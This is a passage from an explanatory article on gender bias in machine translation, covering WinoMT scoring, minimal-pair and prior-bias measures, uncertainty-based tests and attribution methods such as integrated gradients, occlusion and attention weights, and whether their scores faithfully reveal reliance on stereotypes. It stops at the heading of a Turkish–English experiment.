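# Can Attribution Methods Reveal When Translation Systems Rely on Gender Stereotypes?

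## How translation systems choose gender, and how bias is tested

Gender bias in machine translation is the tendency of translation systems to give people a grammatical gender that the source text does not support. It arises because a sentence that leaves a person's gender open in one language may have no equally open translation in another, so the system has to choose. Systems tend to translate nurses as women and engineers as men, and they usually use the masculine form when nothing suggests either gender. Newer research studies why a system made a given choice by using attribution methods, which score how much each word of the input contributed to an output. The usefulness of those scores depends on what the choice consists of and on how far researchers can judge it from the translations alone.

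### Where the choice comes from

Most English words for occupations don't specify gender. "The mechanic" can be a man or a woman, and the rest of the sentence may not indicate which. Spanish, Italian and German have masculine and feminine forms (*el mecánico* and *la mecánica*, *il meccanico* and *la meccanica*, *der Mechaniker* and *die Mechanikerin*), and a translator normally has to choose one. The choice also affects other words in the sentence, because articles and many adjectives agree with the noun. In Russian and Ukrainian, past-tense verbs agree with it too.

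Translating from Turkish creates the reverse problem. The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it", so *o bir mühendis* does not specify the engineer's gender, but the English translation usually begins with "he is" or "she is". The Hungarian pronoun *ő* creates the same problem.

A neural translation system builds a translation piece by piece. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, given the source sentence and the words already written, and uses these probabilities to choose one. In Spanish or Italian, the choice of article often determines the gender before the system reaches the noun. The reader sees only the chosen form, even if the other was nearly as probable.

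In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) made an early large-scale measurement of which gender a translation system chooses. They put 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics into short template sentences in twelve languages with gender-neutral pronouns, then translated the sentences into English with Google Translate. The translations used masculine pronouns much more often than men's share of the jobs would predict.

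That comparison uses employment figures as its benchmark, which is open to dispute. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) describe four possible benchmarks: an even split between "he" and "she", employment shares in the source country, employment shares in the target country, and public perception of which jobs are masculine. They surveyed 1,000 Hungarian adults about these perceptions and found that Google's Hungarian–English translations were closer to them than to employment statistics. Google had by then begun to offer both "he" and "she" versions of single sentences, but users who entered several sentences at once still received only one gender for each.

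A single translation of an ambiguous sentence is therefore hard to call wrong. *Assumed Identities*, by Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, points out that bias in such cases appears only as a pattern across many translations. But when the source contains a gender cue, a word such as "she" that settles the person's gender, one form is correct and researchers can count errors.

### Three causes of a wrong gender

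*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such an error. In the English sentence "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room", the target noun, whose gender the translation must mark, is "housekeeper", and the cue to its gender is "he". In March 2025 ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" into Italian as *la governante*, which is feminine.

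One explanation is that the system relied on an occupational stereotype. Nearly nine in ten US housekeepers are women, and text about housekeepers reflects this. The association the system learned from such text may have outweighed the pronoun.

A masculine default, the tendency to use masculine forms regardless of the occupation or cue, cannot explain a feminine error. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) also obtained a masculine error from ChatGPT, which used the masculine *il contadino* for a farmer whom the English sentence calls "she". A masculine default could explain this error, but so could a stereotype, since most farmers are men. Both causes predict masculine forms for male-dominated occupations, so only female-dominated occupations can distinguish between them.

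The remaining possibility is that the system may fail to link "he" to the housekeeper in the soup sentence, or may link it to the cook instead. In *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models*, Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues (2023) distinguish this failure from bias by noting that a system that assigned gender at random would be unbiased but very bad at linking pronouns to nouns. They measured how often the noun and its pronoun agree in gender in the translation, which gives an upper limit on how often the system linked them correctly. On one standard test set, scores ranged from 49.8 to 78.0 per cent, depending on system and language. Programs built specifically to resolve English pronouns scored between 76.6 and 83.7 per cent on the same sentences.

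In practice, these causes combine. A system that has not linked the pronoun to the noun must still choose a gendered article, and it has little basis for the choice except the stereotype or the default gender.

### WinoMT and its three scores

The test set, WinoMT, comes from *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019). Its English sentences come from two older collections from research on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing.

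*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the smaller collection, Winogender. It pairs each of 60 occupations with a second person, such as a paramedic with a passenger. Two templates per occupation, two ways of naming the second person and three pronouns ("he", "she" and "they") give 720 sentences. People find the sentences easy, and 94.9 per cent of 7,200 responses from online workers matched the intended reading.

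The larger collection is WinoBias, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in a paper also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation, drawn from a list of 40. Some sentences require knowledge of the world to identify whom the pronoun refers to, while in others the syntax is enough. A sentence is stereotypical if it links an occupation to the pronoun of the gender that holds most of its jobs in US labour statistics, and anti-stereotypical if it links the occupation to the other pronoun. This 50 per cent cutoff is crude because it puts salespeople (48 per cent women) and editors (52 per cent) in opposite groups, and gives them the same weight as carpenters (2 per cent) and secretaries (95 per cent). The stereotypes are also based on American labour figures even when the sentences are used in tests of Italian and Ukrainian.

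Together the collections give WinoMT 3,888 sentences, of which 1,826 have a masculine referent, 1,822 a feminine one and 240 a neutral one. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports 1,584 stereotypical sentences, 1,584 anti-stereotypical ones and 720 that are neither. The stereotypical and anti-stereotypical subsets match, so a researcher can compare the same occupations with the pronoun reversed.

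Scoring needs no human translations. The system under test translates every sentence, an alignment program finds the word in the translation that corresponds to the target noun, and a grammatical analyser for the language identifies its gender. To check this procedure, Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers label samples from every system and language. The automatic labels agreed with the human ones 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 90 per cent agreement between the humans. Some errors occur because the word form doesn't show gender, as with nouns after the Italian and French article *l'* and the spelling of certain Hebrew nouns. The procedure also counts an error whenever the analyser detects no gender, which happened in 9 to 13 per cent of sentences for the three language models that Manna and colleagues examined in 2026. WinoMT scores therefore somewhat understate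 a system's accuracy.

Three numbers summarise the result.

- **Accuracy** is the share of sentences in which the target noun has the right gender.
- **ΔG**, the gender gap, is the score on masculine referents minus the score on feminine ones.
- **ΔS**, the stereotype gap, is the score on stereotypical sentences minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones.

Stanovsky and colleagues calculated the two gaps using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For feminine forms, precision is how many of the forms a system marks as feminine should be feminine, and recall is how many of the forms that should be feminine the system marks as feminine. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis, 2020) instead defines ΔS as a difference in accuracy, so ΔS values from different papers are not always comparable.

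One gap can be large while the other is small. In the 2019 tests, Microsoft Translator had an accuracy of 74.1 per cent into German, with a ΔG of 0.0 and a ΔS of 30.2, so it favoured neither gender overall but relied heavily on stereotypes. SYSTRAN's translations into Arabic had a ΔG of 49.4 and a ΔS of 5.3, which is roughly what a masculine default would produce. All six systems in the study did better on stereotypical sentences in every language tested.

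A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one because, as Rudinger and colleagues warned, sentences of this kind can demonstrate bias but not prove its absence. In *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) showed how a high score can mislead. They gave an English–German system brief extra training on simple sentences about one person each, such as "the trainer finished her work", and its accuracy on WinoMT rose from 60.1 to 82.3 per cent. But the system had learned to apply one gender to everybody in a sentence, so the second person, to whom the pronoun does not refer, also took the pronoun's gender more often, by 27.4 percentage points.

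In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found typographical errors in Winogender and sentences that break its template rules. They also objected that Winogender treats different forms of a pronoun, such as "he" and "him", as equivalent, although the systems they tested were worse at resolving object forms.

### Pairs of sentences, and sentences with no cue

Even without such side effects, a correct form does not show that the system used the pronoun. Manna and colleagues discuss this WinoMT sentence: "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books." The correct Italian for "the librarian" here is *la bibliotecaria*. A system that relied on the pronoun would write this, but so would a system that writes *la bibliotecaria* for every librarian. Changing only "she" to "he" distinguishes the two systems, because only the first would switch to *il bibliotecario*.

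Manna and colleagues turned this comparison into a score in 2025. **Minimal pair accuracy** is the share of he/she pairs in which the system gets the target noun's gender right both times. It cannot exceed the lower of the system's accuracies on the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical subsets, and may be far below it. A system that is right on 75 per cent of one subset and 50 per cent of the other could have a minimal pair accuracy anywhere from 25 to 50 per cent, depending on how many of its successes fall in the same pairs. In every model they tested, minimal pair accuracy was well below ordinary accuracy.

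A failed pair doesn't show which gender the system defaults to, so in 2026 Manna and colleagues added a measure of that default. They replaced "he" or "she" with "they" in the WinoMT sentences, which removes the gender cue, so no answer is right or wrong. **Prior bias** is the resulting split between masculine and feminine forms, excluding cases with no detectable gender.

Calculating the scores of some idealised systems shows what each measure can detect. Suppose half the occupations are stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, and every occupation appears equally often with "he" and "she".

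| Rule the system follows | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | Minimal pair accuracy | Prior bias (masculine : feminine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 | 0% | 50 : 50 |
| Always masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 | 0% | 100 : 0 |
| A coin toss for each noun | 50% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 50 : 50 |
| The pronoun's gender for every person | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% | depends on its fallback |

Accuracy does not distinguish a system that follows stereotypes from one that defaults to the masculine or one that picks at random, but the two gaps do. Prior bias detects the masculine default, but it shows no bias in a system that follows stereotypes perfectly unless the researcher breaks the figure down by occupation. A minimal pair accuracy below 25 per cent is worse than chance and means that a fixed preference for one form is overriding the cue. The bottom row shows the behaviour that Saunders and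 colleagues found. When a system passes a pair, the pronoun must have changed the output, because nothing else in the sentence differed. Proving that the system linked the pronoun to the correct noun requires a check on the second noun.

### Uncertainty as a test

Prior bias measures which form a system writes when there is no cue, but not how close it came to writing the other form. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, measured the whole spread of translations a model might produce. They require an unbiased model to prefer the correct form when the source makes the gender clear, and to be more uncertain when it doesn't.

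Their test sentences include three about a mechanic who called to say that "he", "she" or "they" had completed the repair. For each source sentence, they randomly sampled 128 translations from the model and used them to compute surprisal and entropy. Surprisal is high for a translation unlike the ones the model usually produces. Entropy is the average surprisal over the model's own translations, and it is low when the samples are nearly all alike.

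The study compared three versions of entropy, each with a different definition of "alike". Semantic entropy groups translations that a separate language model classifies as having the same meaning. Gender entropy groups them by the detected gender of the target noun. Similarity-sensitive entropy, which worked best, uses a graded measure of how close two sentences are in meaning, so it also picks up gender marking on verbs and adjectives.

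Each condition then yields a score, and lower is better for both:

ΔI = (I(correct) − I(incorrect)) / average of the two

ΔH = (H(unambiguous) − H(ambiguous)) / average of the two

Here I is the surprisal of a translation, and H is the entropy for a source sentence. A negative ΔI means that the model gives the wrong gender a lower probability than the right one. A negative ΔH means that the model is less certain when the gender is ambiguous, as it should be.

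On the WinoMT sentences with a cue, ΔI with the similarity-sensitive measure correlated strongly with gender accuracy across systems (a rank correlation of −0.84). Gender entropy, the most direct of the three measures, showed no significant relation to accuracy, and none of the measures did on a second dataset, mGeNTE. The evidence for the method therefore comes from only one measure on one set of sentences.

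The ambiguous sentences gave the more interesting result. The table shows gender accuracy on sentences with a cue, along with ΔH, for three of the four systems. OPUS-MT and M2M100 are dedicated translation models, and Tower+ is a larger language model tuned for translation.

| Target language | OPUS-MT: accuracy | ΔH | M2M100: accuracy | ΔH | Tower+: accuracy | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68.0% | 0.09 | 70.8% | 0.19 | 86.9% | −0.15 |
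| French | 64.3% | 0.20 | 61.7% | 0.14 | 75.8% | −0.74 |
| Ukrainian | 45.3% | −0.10 | 47.8% | −0.11 | 57.6% | −0.73 |
| Russian | 48.6% | −0.08 | 48.5% | −0.25 | 51.4% | −0.48 |

OPUS-MT and M2M100 are far more accurate into Spanish and French than into Ukrainian and Russian, but in Spanish and French they are more certain when the gender is open than when a cue settles it. Tower+ is the most accurate system in every language, and its ΔH is negative in all of them, meaning it is less certain when the gender is open. An auditor therefore cannot use a system's accuracy on sentences with a gender cue to predict how it behaves on sentences without one.

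In the mechanic sentences, all 128 of OPUS-MT's translations in each of the four languages used a masculine noun for both "he" and "they". For "she", 43 of the 128 Spanish translations were feminine, as were 72 of the Ukrainian and none of the Russian. The study also tested a version of OPUS-MT altered to remove gender associations from its internal representations of occupation words. In Ukrainian, this version always used the feminine for "she", which would have been a perfect score on a test of accuracy alone, but it also always used the feminine for "they".

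Readers can take "they" as plural, and models can presumably translate it that way, which adds variety to the translations that is unrelated to gender. This may account for some of the extra entropy on ambiguous sentences.

### Testing with probabilities alone

Sampling and comparing many translations requires a lot of tooling, and WinoMT's standard procedure needs a grammatical analyser for each language. Contrastive conditioning, which Vamvas and Sennrich proposed in 2021, needs only output probabilities. The system under test translates the original sentence once. The researcher then writes versions of the source that state the gender explicitly, such as "the female mechanic" and "the male mechanic". A second translation model, the evaluator, computes the probability of that translation given each version. If the translation contains *la mecánica*, the "female" source should make it more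 probable. The test counts the translation as correct when the source with the right gender gives it the higher probability.

*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) applied this method to models that translate WinoMT's English sentences into Swahili, Igbo and Bambara. Its Swahili scores lie between 49.2 and 52.9 per cent, close to chance, but this may mean only that the translations had no gender marking to detect. Prates and colleagues list Swahili among the languages whose simple sentences never mark gender, and a translation that marks no gender should be about equally probable under either source. The scores also depend on the evaluator, which may itself be biased towards gender stereotypes.

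All the methods described here are behavioural bias tests, which assess a system from its outputs or output probabilities, usually after a controlled change to the input. They can show that a pronoun made no difference, but they are much less informative about which words did. When ChatGPT translated a male housekeeper as *la governante*, the noun "housekeeper" was the most likely cause, but "clean", "soup" and the mention of a cook could also have influenced the gender.

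Such words can affect the gender a system chooses. Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before the nouns for women in WinoMT and "handsome" before the nouns for men, and Google Translate's accuracy into Spanish rose from 53.1 to 63.5 per cent, even though the pronouns already showed each person's gender. The researchers chose these two adjectives because they expected them to have an effect. For an ordinary sentence, nobody knows beforehand which words to change, so it is still unclear which parts of the input drove the choice of gender.

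## What an attribution score says about a gender choice

Attribution scores, also called saliency scores, rate how much each word of an ordinary sentence contributed to one choice in the output, so nobody has to guess beforehand which words to change. A system writes its translation piece by piece, so a full set of scores is a table with a row for each input word and a column for each output word, as Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues explain in *Inseq* (2023), the paper on their attribution software. A gender audit needs only the columns for the target noun and its article. Several methods can compute these scores, and their results may differ for the same sentence.

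### Choosing what to explain

Suppose a system translates "the mechanic" into Spanish as *la mecánica*. If a researcher attributes the probability of *mecánica* alone, "mechanic" will probably get the highest score, because without it the system would not have written about a mechanic. The score therefore mixes evidence for the occupation with evidence for the gender.

**Contrastive attribution** separates the two by attributing the difference between two possible outputs. For a gender choice, the quantity to explain is

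F(x) = log p(feminine form) − log p(masculine form)

where x is the input and p is the probability the system assigns to each form. F is positive when the feminine form is more probable and negative when the masculine form is. Anything in the input that makes both forms more probable by the same factor cancels out. A word with a positive score pushed the choice towards the feminine, and a word with a negative score pushed it towards the masculine.

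*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) adapts three existing attribution methods to contrasts of this kind. It subtracts the model's raw output scores, called logits, instead of log probabilities. The difference is the same for two candidates for the same next piece, because converting logits into log probabilities subtracts the same constant from both.

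They tested the idea on English sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself", where "Katherine" rules out "himself". In the language model GPT-2, ordinary gradient scores ranked an average of 1.38 other tokens above the name that indicates the gender, which was worse than random scores (0.71). Contrastive gradient scores reduced this average to 0.47. But in a second model, GPT-Neo, two of the three methods did worse on these sentences in their contrastive form.

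Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. Attention heads are the components through which a transformer moves information between words. The researchers looked for heads that would improve the translation of ambiguous English pronouns into German if they attended more to the relevant context. They ranked the heads by gradients and scored each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 when all the useful heads come first. For EuroLLM 1.7B, the ranking scored 0.005 with gradients of the correct word's log probability and 0.536 with gradients of a contrast between correct and incorrect words.

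The score also depends on how the two gender forms are contrasted. Many studies subtract one form's probability from the other's, but Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, show that this can fail when the system strongly prefers one form. Suppose the feminine form has a probability of 0.90 and the masculine form 0.01, and hiding part of the input halves both. The odds are still 90 to 1, so the hidden part had no bearing on gender. But the difference falls from 0.89 to 0.445, so the hidden part gets a high score.

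In their English–French speech translation data, score maps based on the plain difference had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary, non-contrastive maps. Conti and colleagues replaced the difference with one form's share of the two probabilities:

share = p(feminine) / (p(feminine) + p(masculine))

The correlation then fell to 0.33. In the invented case the share stays at 0.989, and the hidden part correctly scores zero. F has the same advantage, since the share equals 1 / (1 + e^(−F)) and both depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) found a related pattern in text classification, where contrastive and ordinary explanations are more alike when the model is more certain.

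If a system splits the Spanish *profesora* into the pieces *profesor* and *a*, the piece *profesor* begins both the masculine and the feminine word, so its probability overstates the probability of the masculine word. Conti and colleagues avoid this by counting a sequence of pieces as a complete word only if a new word or a punctuation mark follows.

### Gradients

A neural network represents each input piece as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The gradient of F supplies a slope for each of these numbers, which is the rate at which F would change if that number rose slightly and everything else stayed the same. Plain gradient attribution uses the overall size of a word's slopes as its score:

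score(word) = ‖∂F/∂x‖

Here x is the word's embedding, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures a vector's length. The method treats the network as roughly linear near the input, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out.

A slope measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. F may respond steeply to a number that is close to zero in this sentence and so contributes little. Gradient × input allows for this by multiplying each slope by the number itself and adding up the results:

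score(word) = Σ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

If F were linear, this would be exactly what the word contributed. Networks aren't linear, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of how the score can fail. Its function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both gradient methods give x a score of zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0. A pronoun that already makes one gender nearly certain could get a low score for the same reason, particularly if the researcher attributes a probability, which flattens out near 1.

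Their solution, **integrated gradients**, measures the slope along a whole path instead of at one point. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. Each number's score is the distance it travels multiplied by its average slope on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the small example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, the distance is 2, and the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. The method always accounts for the whole change, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

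Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at steps along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the right value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly non-linear. *A Tale of Pronouns* (Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2023) used 16 steps on much larger models. Completeness provides a way to check whether there are enough steps, since the scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′).

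For translation, the baseline sets every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. Sundararajan and colleagues used this baseline to attribute the German translation of "good morning ladies and gentlemen" to its source words. As expected, *Morgen* got most of its score from "morning" and *und* from "and". Identifying which source word an output word translates, as in this example, is easier than identifying where its gender came from.

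### Occlusion

Occlusion hides part of the input and measures how the output changes:

score(word) = F(x) − F(x without the word)

Yin and Neubig point out that this measures an effect directly, while gradients only approximate it. It also takes more computation, because the system has to run again for every word.

The main objection is that a sentence with a hidden word may be unlike anything in the training data, so the system's response to it may reveal little about how the system handled the full sentence. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, raise this problem for all methods that delete words outright. If a researcher hides "she" in "the mechanic called because she had finished", F will change partly because the pronoun is gone and partly because the sentence is now ungrammatical. Replacing "she"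 with "he", as in a minimal pair, keeps the sentence grammatical.

Occlusion can also underestimate the influence of words that provide the same information. If a sentence contains both "she" and "her", hiding either one leaves the other in place, so F may barely change and both words may get low scores, even if together they determined the gender.

The opposite happens when two elements are both necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with both baselines at zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could arrive, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective". Occlusion would give each input full credit, because hiding either one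 reduces the output to zero, and its scores would add up to twice the output. A gender cue may likewise have no uniquely correct share of the credit if it affects the target noun only when the system also links the two words.

### Attention weights

A transformer updates its representation of each position in a text by mixing in information from other positions. The attention weights are the shares of that mixture. For the position that the network is updating, the weight on position i and the result of the mixing are

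weightᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

output = Σ weightᵢ × vᵢ

The query q belongs to the position that the network is updating, the key kᵢ and the value vᵢ belong to position i, and d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The softmax function makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. The value carries the information that the network passes on.

The system computes these weights anyway, so extracting them takes almost no extra computation. But their formula does not include F, so an attention weight cannot show whether a word favours the feminine or the masculine, or whether it affects gender rather than vocabulary or tense. A high weight also adds very little to the output if its value vector is close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues objected, before transformers were common, that attention is only one route by which an input word can influence an output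 word.

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, average the weights over all layers and heads, which can hide a specialised head. In a model with six layers of eight heads, if one head puts a weight of 0.96 on "she" and the other 47 put none, the average is 0.02. Manna and colleagues instead record the weight on the gender cue separately for each head in each layer as the model generates the target noun and its article.

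Even a head-by-head analysis may not identify the heads that matter. Maka and colleagues compared how much each attention head attended to the relevant context with the effect of forcing it to do so. They found that average attention to that context was not necessarily related to the model's performance.

Value zeroing combines attention with occlusion. It sets one word's value vector to zero, leaves the attention weights as they were, and measures how much the direction of the resulting representation changes:

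score(word) = 1 − cos(representation without the word's value, original representation)

This avoids deleting a word from the sentence, and it accounts for the information the word passes on as well as its weight. But the change in the representation may have nothing to do with gender.

### From raw numbers to one score per word

Gradient methods produce a number for every dimension of every input piece, and a word such as "housekeeper" may consist of several pieces. Researchers have to merge these numbers into one score for the word, and how they do it can change what the score means.

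Attanasio and colleagues first merge the pieces of a word by keeping the number with the largest absolute value in each dimension, along with its sign, so 0.01, −0.3 and 0.1 become −0.3. Then they take the Euclidean norm across the dimensions (the square root of the sum of the squares). Nourbakhsh and colleagues also use this norm, while Yin and Neubig use the sum of absolute values for their plain gradient scores.

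A norm is never negative, so the second step discards the sign that Attanasio and colleagues preserve in the first. Two words that pushed F by 2.5 in opposite directions can end up with the same score. With a contrastive gradient, swapping the feminine and masculine forms reverses every slope but leaves the norm unchanged, so the scores are the same whether the question is "why feminine instead of masculine?" or the reverse. Yin and Neubig left gradient norms out of a study with human users partly because the norms give no direction.

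Norms also break completeness. If a word's integrated gradients are +3 in one dimension and −3 in another, its net contribution is zero, but its Euclidean norm is about 4.2. Summing the dimensions instead would keep the sign and the total. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried averaging, which also keeps the sign, and got worse results than with the norm. However, they were testing how well the scores helped another system translate, and the sign may matter less for that than for gender.

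Researchers must also decide whether to score only the source sentence or also the words the system has already written. In an example from Yin and Neubig, a system is translating "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today" into French and has so far written *J'ai commandé un nouveau vase et*. The next word could be *il* or *elle*. The contrastive scores show that the choice of *il* relied on the French words *nouveau vase*, which are already masculine, as well as on the English "vase".

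The same thing can happen with occupations, where the article often determines the gender before the noun is chosen. A low score for "she" at *mecánica* may mean that the pronoun had no effect, or that it affected the earlier choice of *la*. To distinguish between these, a researcher also needs scores for the choice of article, and scores for the translated words as well as the source words.

### A worked example

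The following system is invented and much simpler than any real one. It adds up fixed contributions to F and chooses the feminine form of a target noun if the total is positive.

| Element | Contribution to F |
|---|---|
| Default, present in every sentence | −1.0 |
| "mechanic" | −2.0 |
| "nurse" | +1.5 |
| "she" | +2.5 |
| "he" | −2.5 |

The baseline is an input with no noun or pronoun, so F(baseline) is −1.0. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give each word exactly the contribution in the table, because the system is linear. Any difficulty in this example therefore comes from interpreting the scores, not computing them.

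| Sentence | Noun's score | Pronoun's score | Sum of scores | Total F | Form | Pronoun's share, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mechanic … she | −2.0 | +2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | masculine (wrong) | 56% |
| mechanic … he | −2.0 | −2.5 | −4.5 | −5.5 | masculine | 56% |
| nurse … she | +1.5 | +2.5 | +4.0 | +3.0 | feminine | 63% |
| nurse … he | +1.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | masculine | 63% |

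A system can produce a stereotyped output even when the pronoun has a large score. In "mechanic … she", the pronoun has the largest score of any word, but the system still produces the masculine form. Changing "she" to "he" lowers F by 5.0, the same amount as in the nurse pair, which the system passes. The pairs differ in the combined contribution of the noun and the default. It is −3.0 for "mechanic", which is more than "she" can offset, but +0.5 for "nurse", which either pronoun can outweigh. Minimal pair accuracy tests whether the pronoun outweighs everything else, which can't be determined from the size of its score alone.

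Without signs, the sentence that fails looks much like the one that passes. The pronoun accounts for 2.5 of 4.5 points (about 56 per cent) in "mechanic … she" and 2.5 of 4.0 points (about 63 per cent) in "nurse … she". The noun opposes the pronoun in the first sentence and supports it in the second, but a norm discards the sign that would show this. The pronoun's share is also about 63 per cent in "nurse … he", where the noun opposes it.

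The masculine default gets no attribution because its −1.0 is in the baseline, and completeness distributes only the difference between F(x) and F(baseline) among the words. The scores in "mechanic … she" add up to +0.5, which would suggest a feminine form. A researcher who looked only at the scores would blame "mechanic" for the error. But the error also depended on the default. Without it, the total would be +0.5 and the translation would be correct.

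Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to the whole output. The probability of one particular word easily meets this condition, because an empty input should make it very small. F would be zero at the baseline only if the system favoured neither gender when it had no information, so a system with a masculine default would not meet the condition. Researchers can still compute F(baseline) and report it beside the scores. But an input of zeros is not a real sentence, so prior bias, which measures what the system does with real sentences that have no cue, is the better test for a default.

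The same problem affects methods that hide parts of the input. Conti and colleagues suggest that if a speech translation system produces masculine forms by default, no feature of the recording triggers them, and hiding features cannot change them to feminine ones.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The scores in the invented example are exact. For a real system, nobody has the table of contributions, so researchers need some other reason to trust the scores.

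Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. **Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. **Plausibility** is how convincing the explanation is to people. When ChatGPT translated a male housekeeper as *la governante*, a map that highlighted "housekeeper" would be plausible because it fits the familiar stereotype that housekeepers are women, but it might still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when somebody relies on it for a serious decision, and a bias audit could easily lead to such a decision.

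They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject comparisons with the words that a model ought to have used. By this standard, Yin and Neubig's result with "Katherine" and "herself" is mainly evidence of plausibility, since it shows agreement with the rules of grammar, and a biased model may well use words that those rules don't make relevant. The overlap that *What Triggers my Model?* (2025) found between the words that attribution marks as important and the words that people associate with a gender is also mainly evidence of plausibility.

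An attribution map can also be useful without being faithful. In *Quantifying the Overlap* (2025), Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer gave a new translation system attribution maps from another system as extra input. For French–English, the new system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 28.8 without maps, 30.0 with plain gradients and 40.0 with attention, so the methods clearly capture different things. But the researchers computed the maps from the source sentence and its translation together, so a map can help by showing which words correspond, whether or not it reflects how the first system reached its output. In the larger 2026 study, attention maps from one model gave some of the biggest improvements, while those from another made German–English translation worse in three of four set-ups.

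Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain them alike. Attention can fail this test, because researchers have trained models that imitate another model's predictions but have different attention patterns. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it makes similar decisions. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently. This assumption makes a score for each word meaningful.

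The invented system satisfies this assumption of independence by design, but a real system that handles pronouns properly cannot, because the effect of "she" on the translation of "mechanic" should depend on whom "she" refers to. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs. A high score for "she" could therefore come from a system that resolves the pronoun correctly or from one that gives everyone in the sentence the pronoun's gender.

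Researchers usually test a map by removing words according to their scores. If the map is faithful, removing the highest-scoring words should change the output a great deal (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should preserve it (sufficiency). Like occlusion, these tests have the weakness of creating unnatural sentences. A gentler version blanks out each word at random, with a probability that depends on its score. Huang and Chan found that this version favours methods with high average scores, because these leave more of the text in place in the sufficiency test. They therefore rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. Their own gradient method then did well on comprehensiveness in text classification and generation with the language models Llama and Mistral, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

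Jacovi and Goldberg think a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never exist, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and type of input. For gender in translation, that means testing the scores against changes in the system's output, or against biases that researchers have planted, so that they know the right explanation in advance.

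## Turkish to English: attribution scores ranked against employment figures

Turkish sentences such as *O bir teknisyen* ("he/she is a technician") make it fairly easy to compare attribution scores with behaviour. The pronoun *o* does not indicate gender and *bir* means "a", so if a system writes "he" for one occupation and "she" for another, the occupation word must have caused the difference. In 2023 Sarti and colleagues used such sentences to demonstrate Inseq, their Python toolkit for computing attribution scores.

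Inseq applies existing attribution methods, including gradients, attention weights and occlusion, to models that generate text. It can score both the source words and the words the system has already generated. It can also compute scores for a translation the researcher supplies, such as "she is a technician", even if the system would have produced "he".

### The experiment

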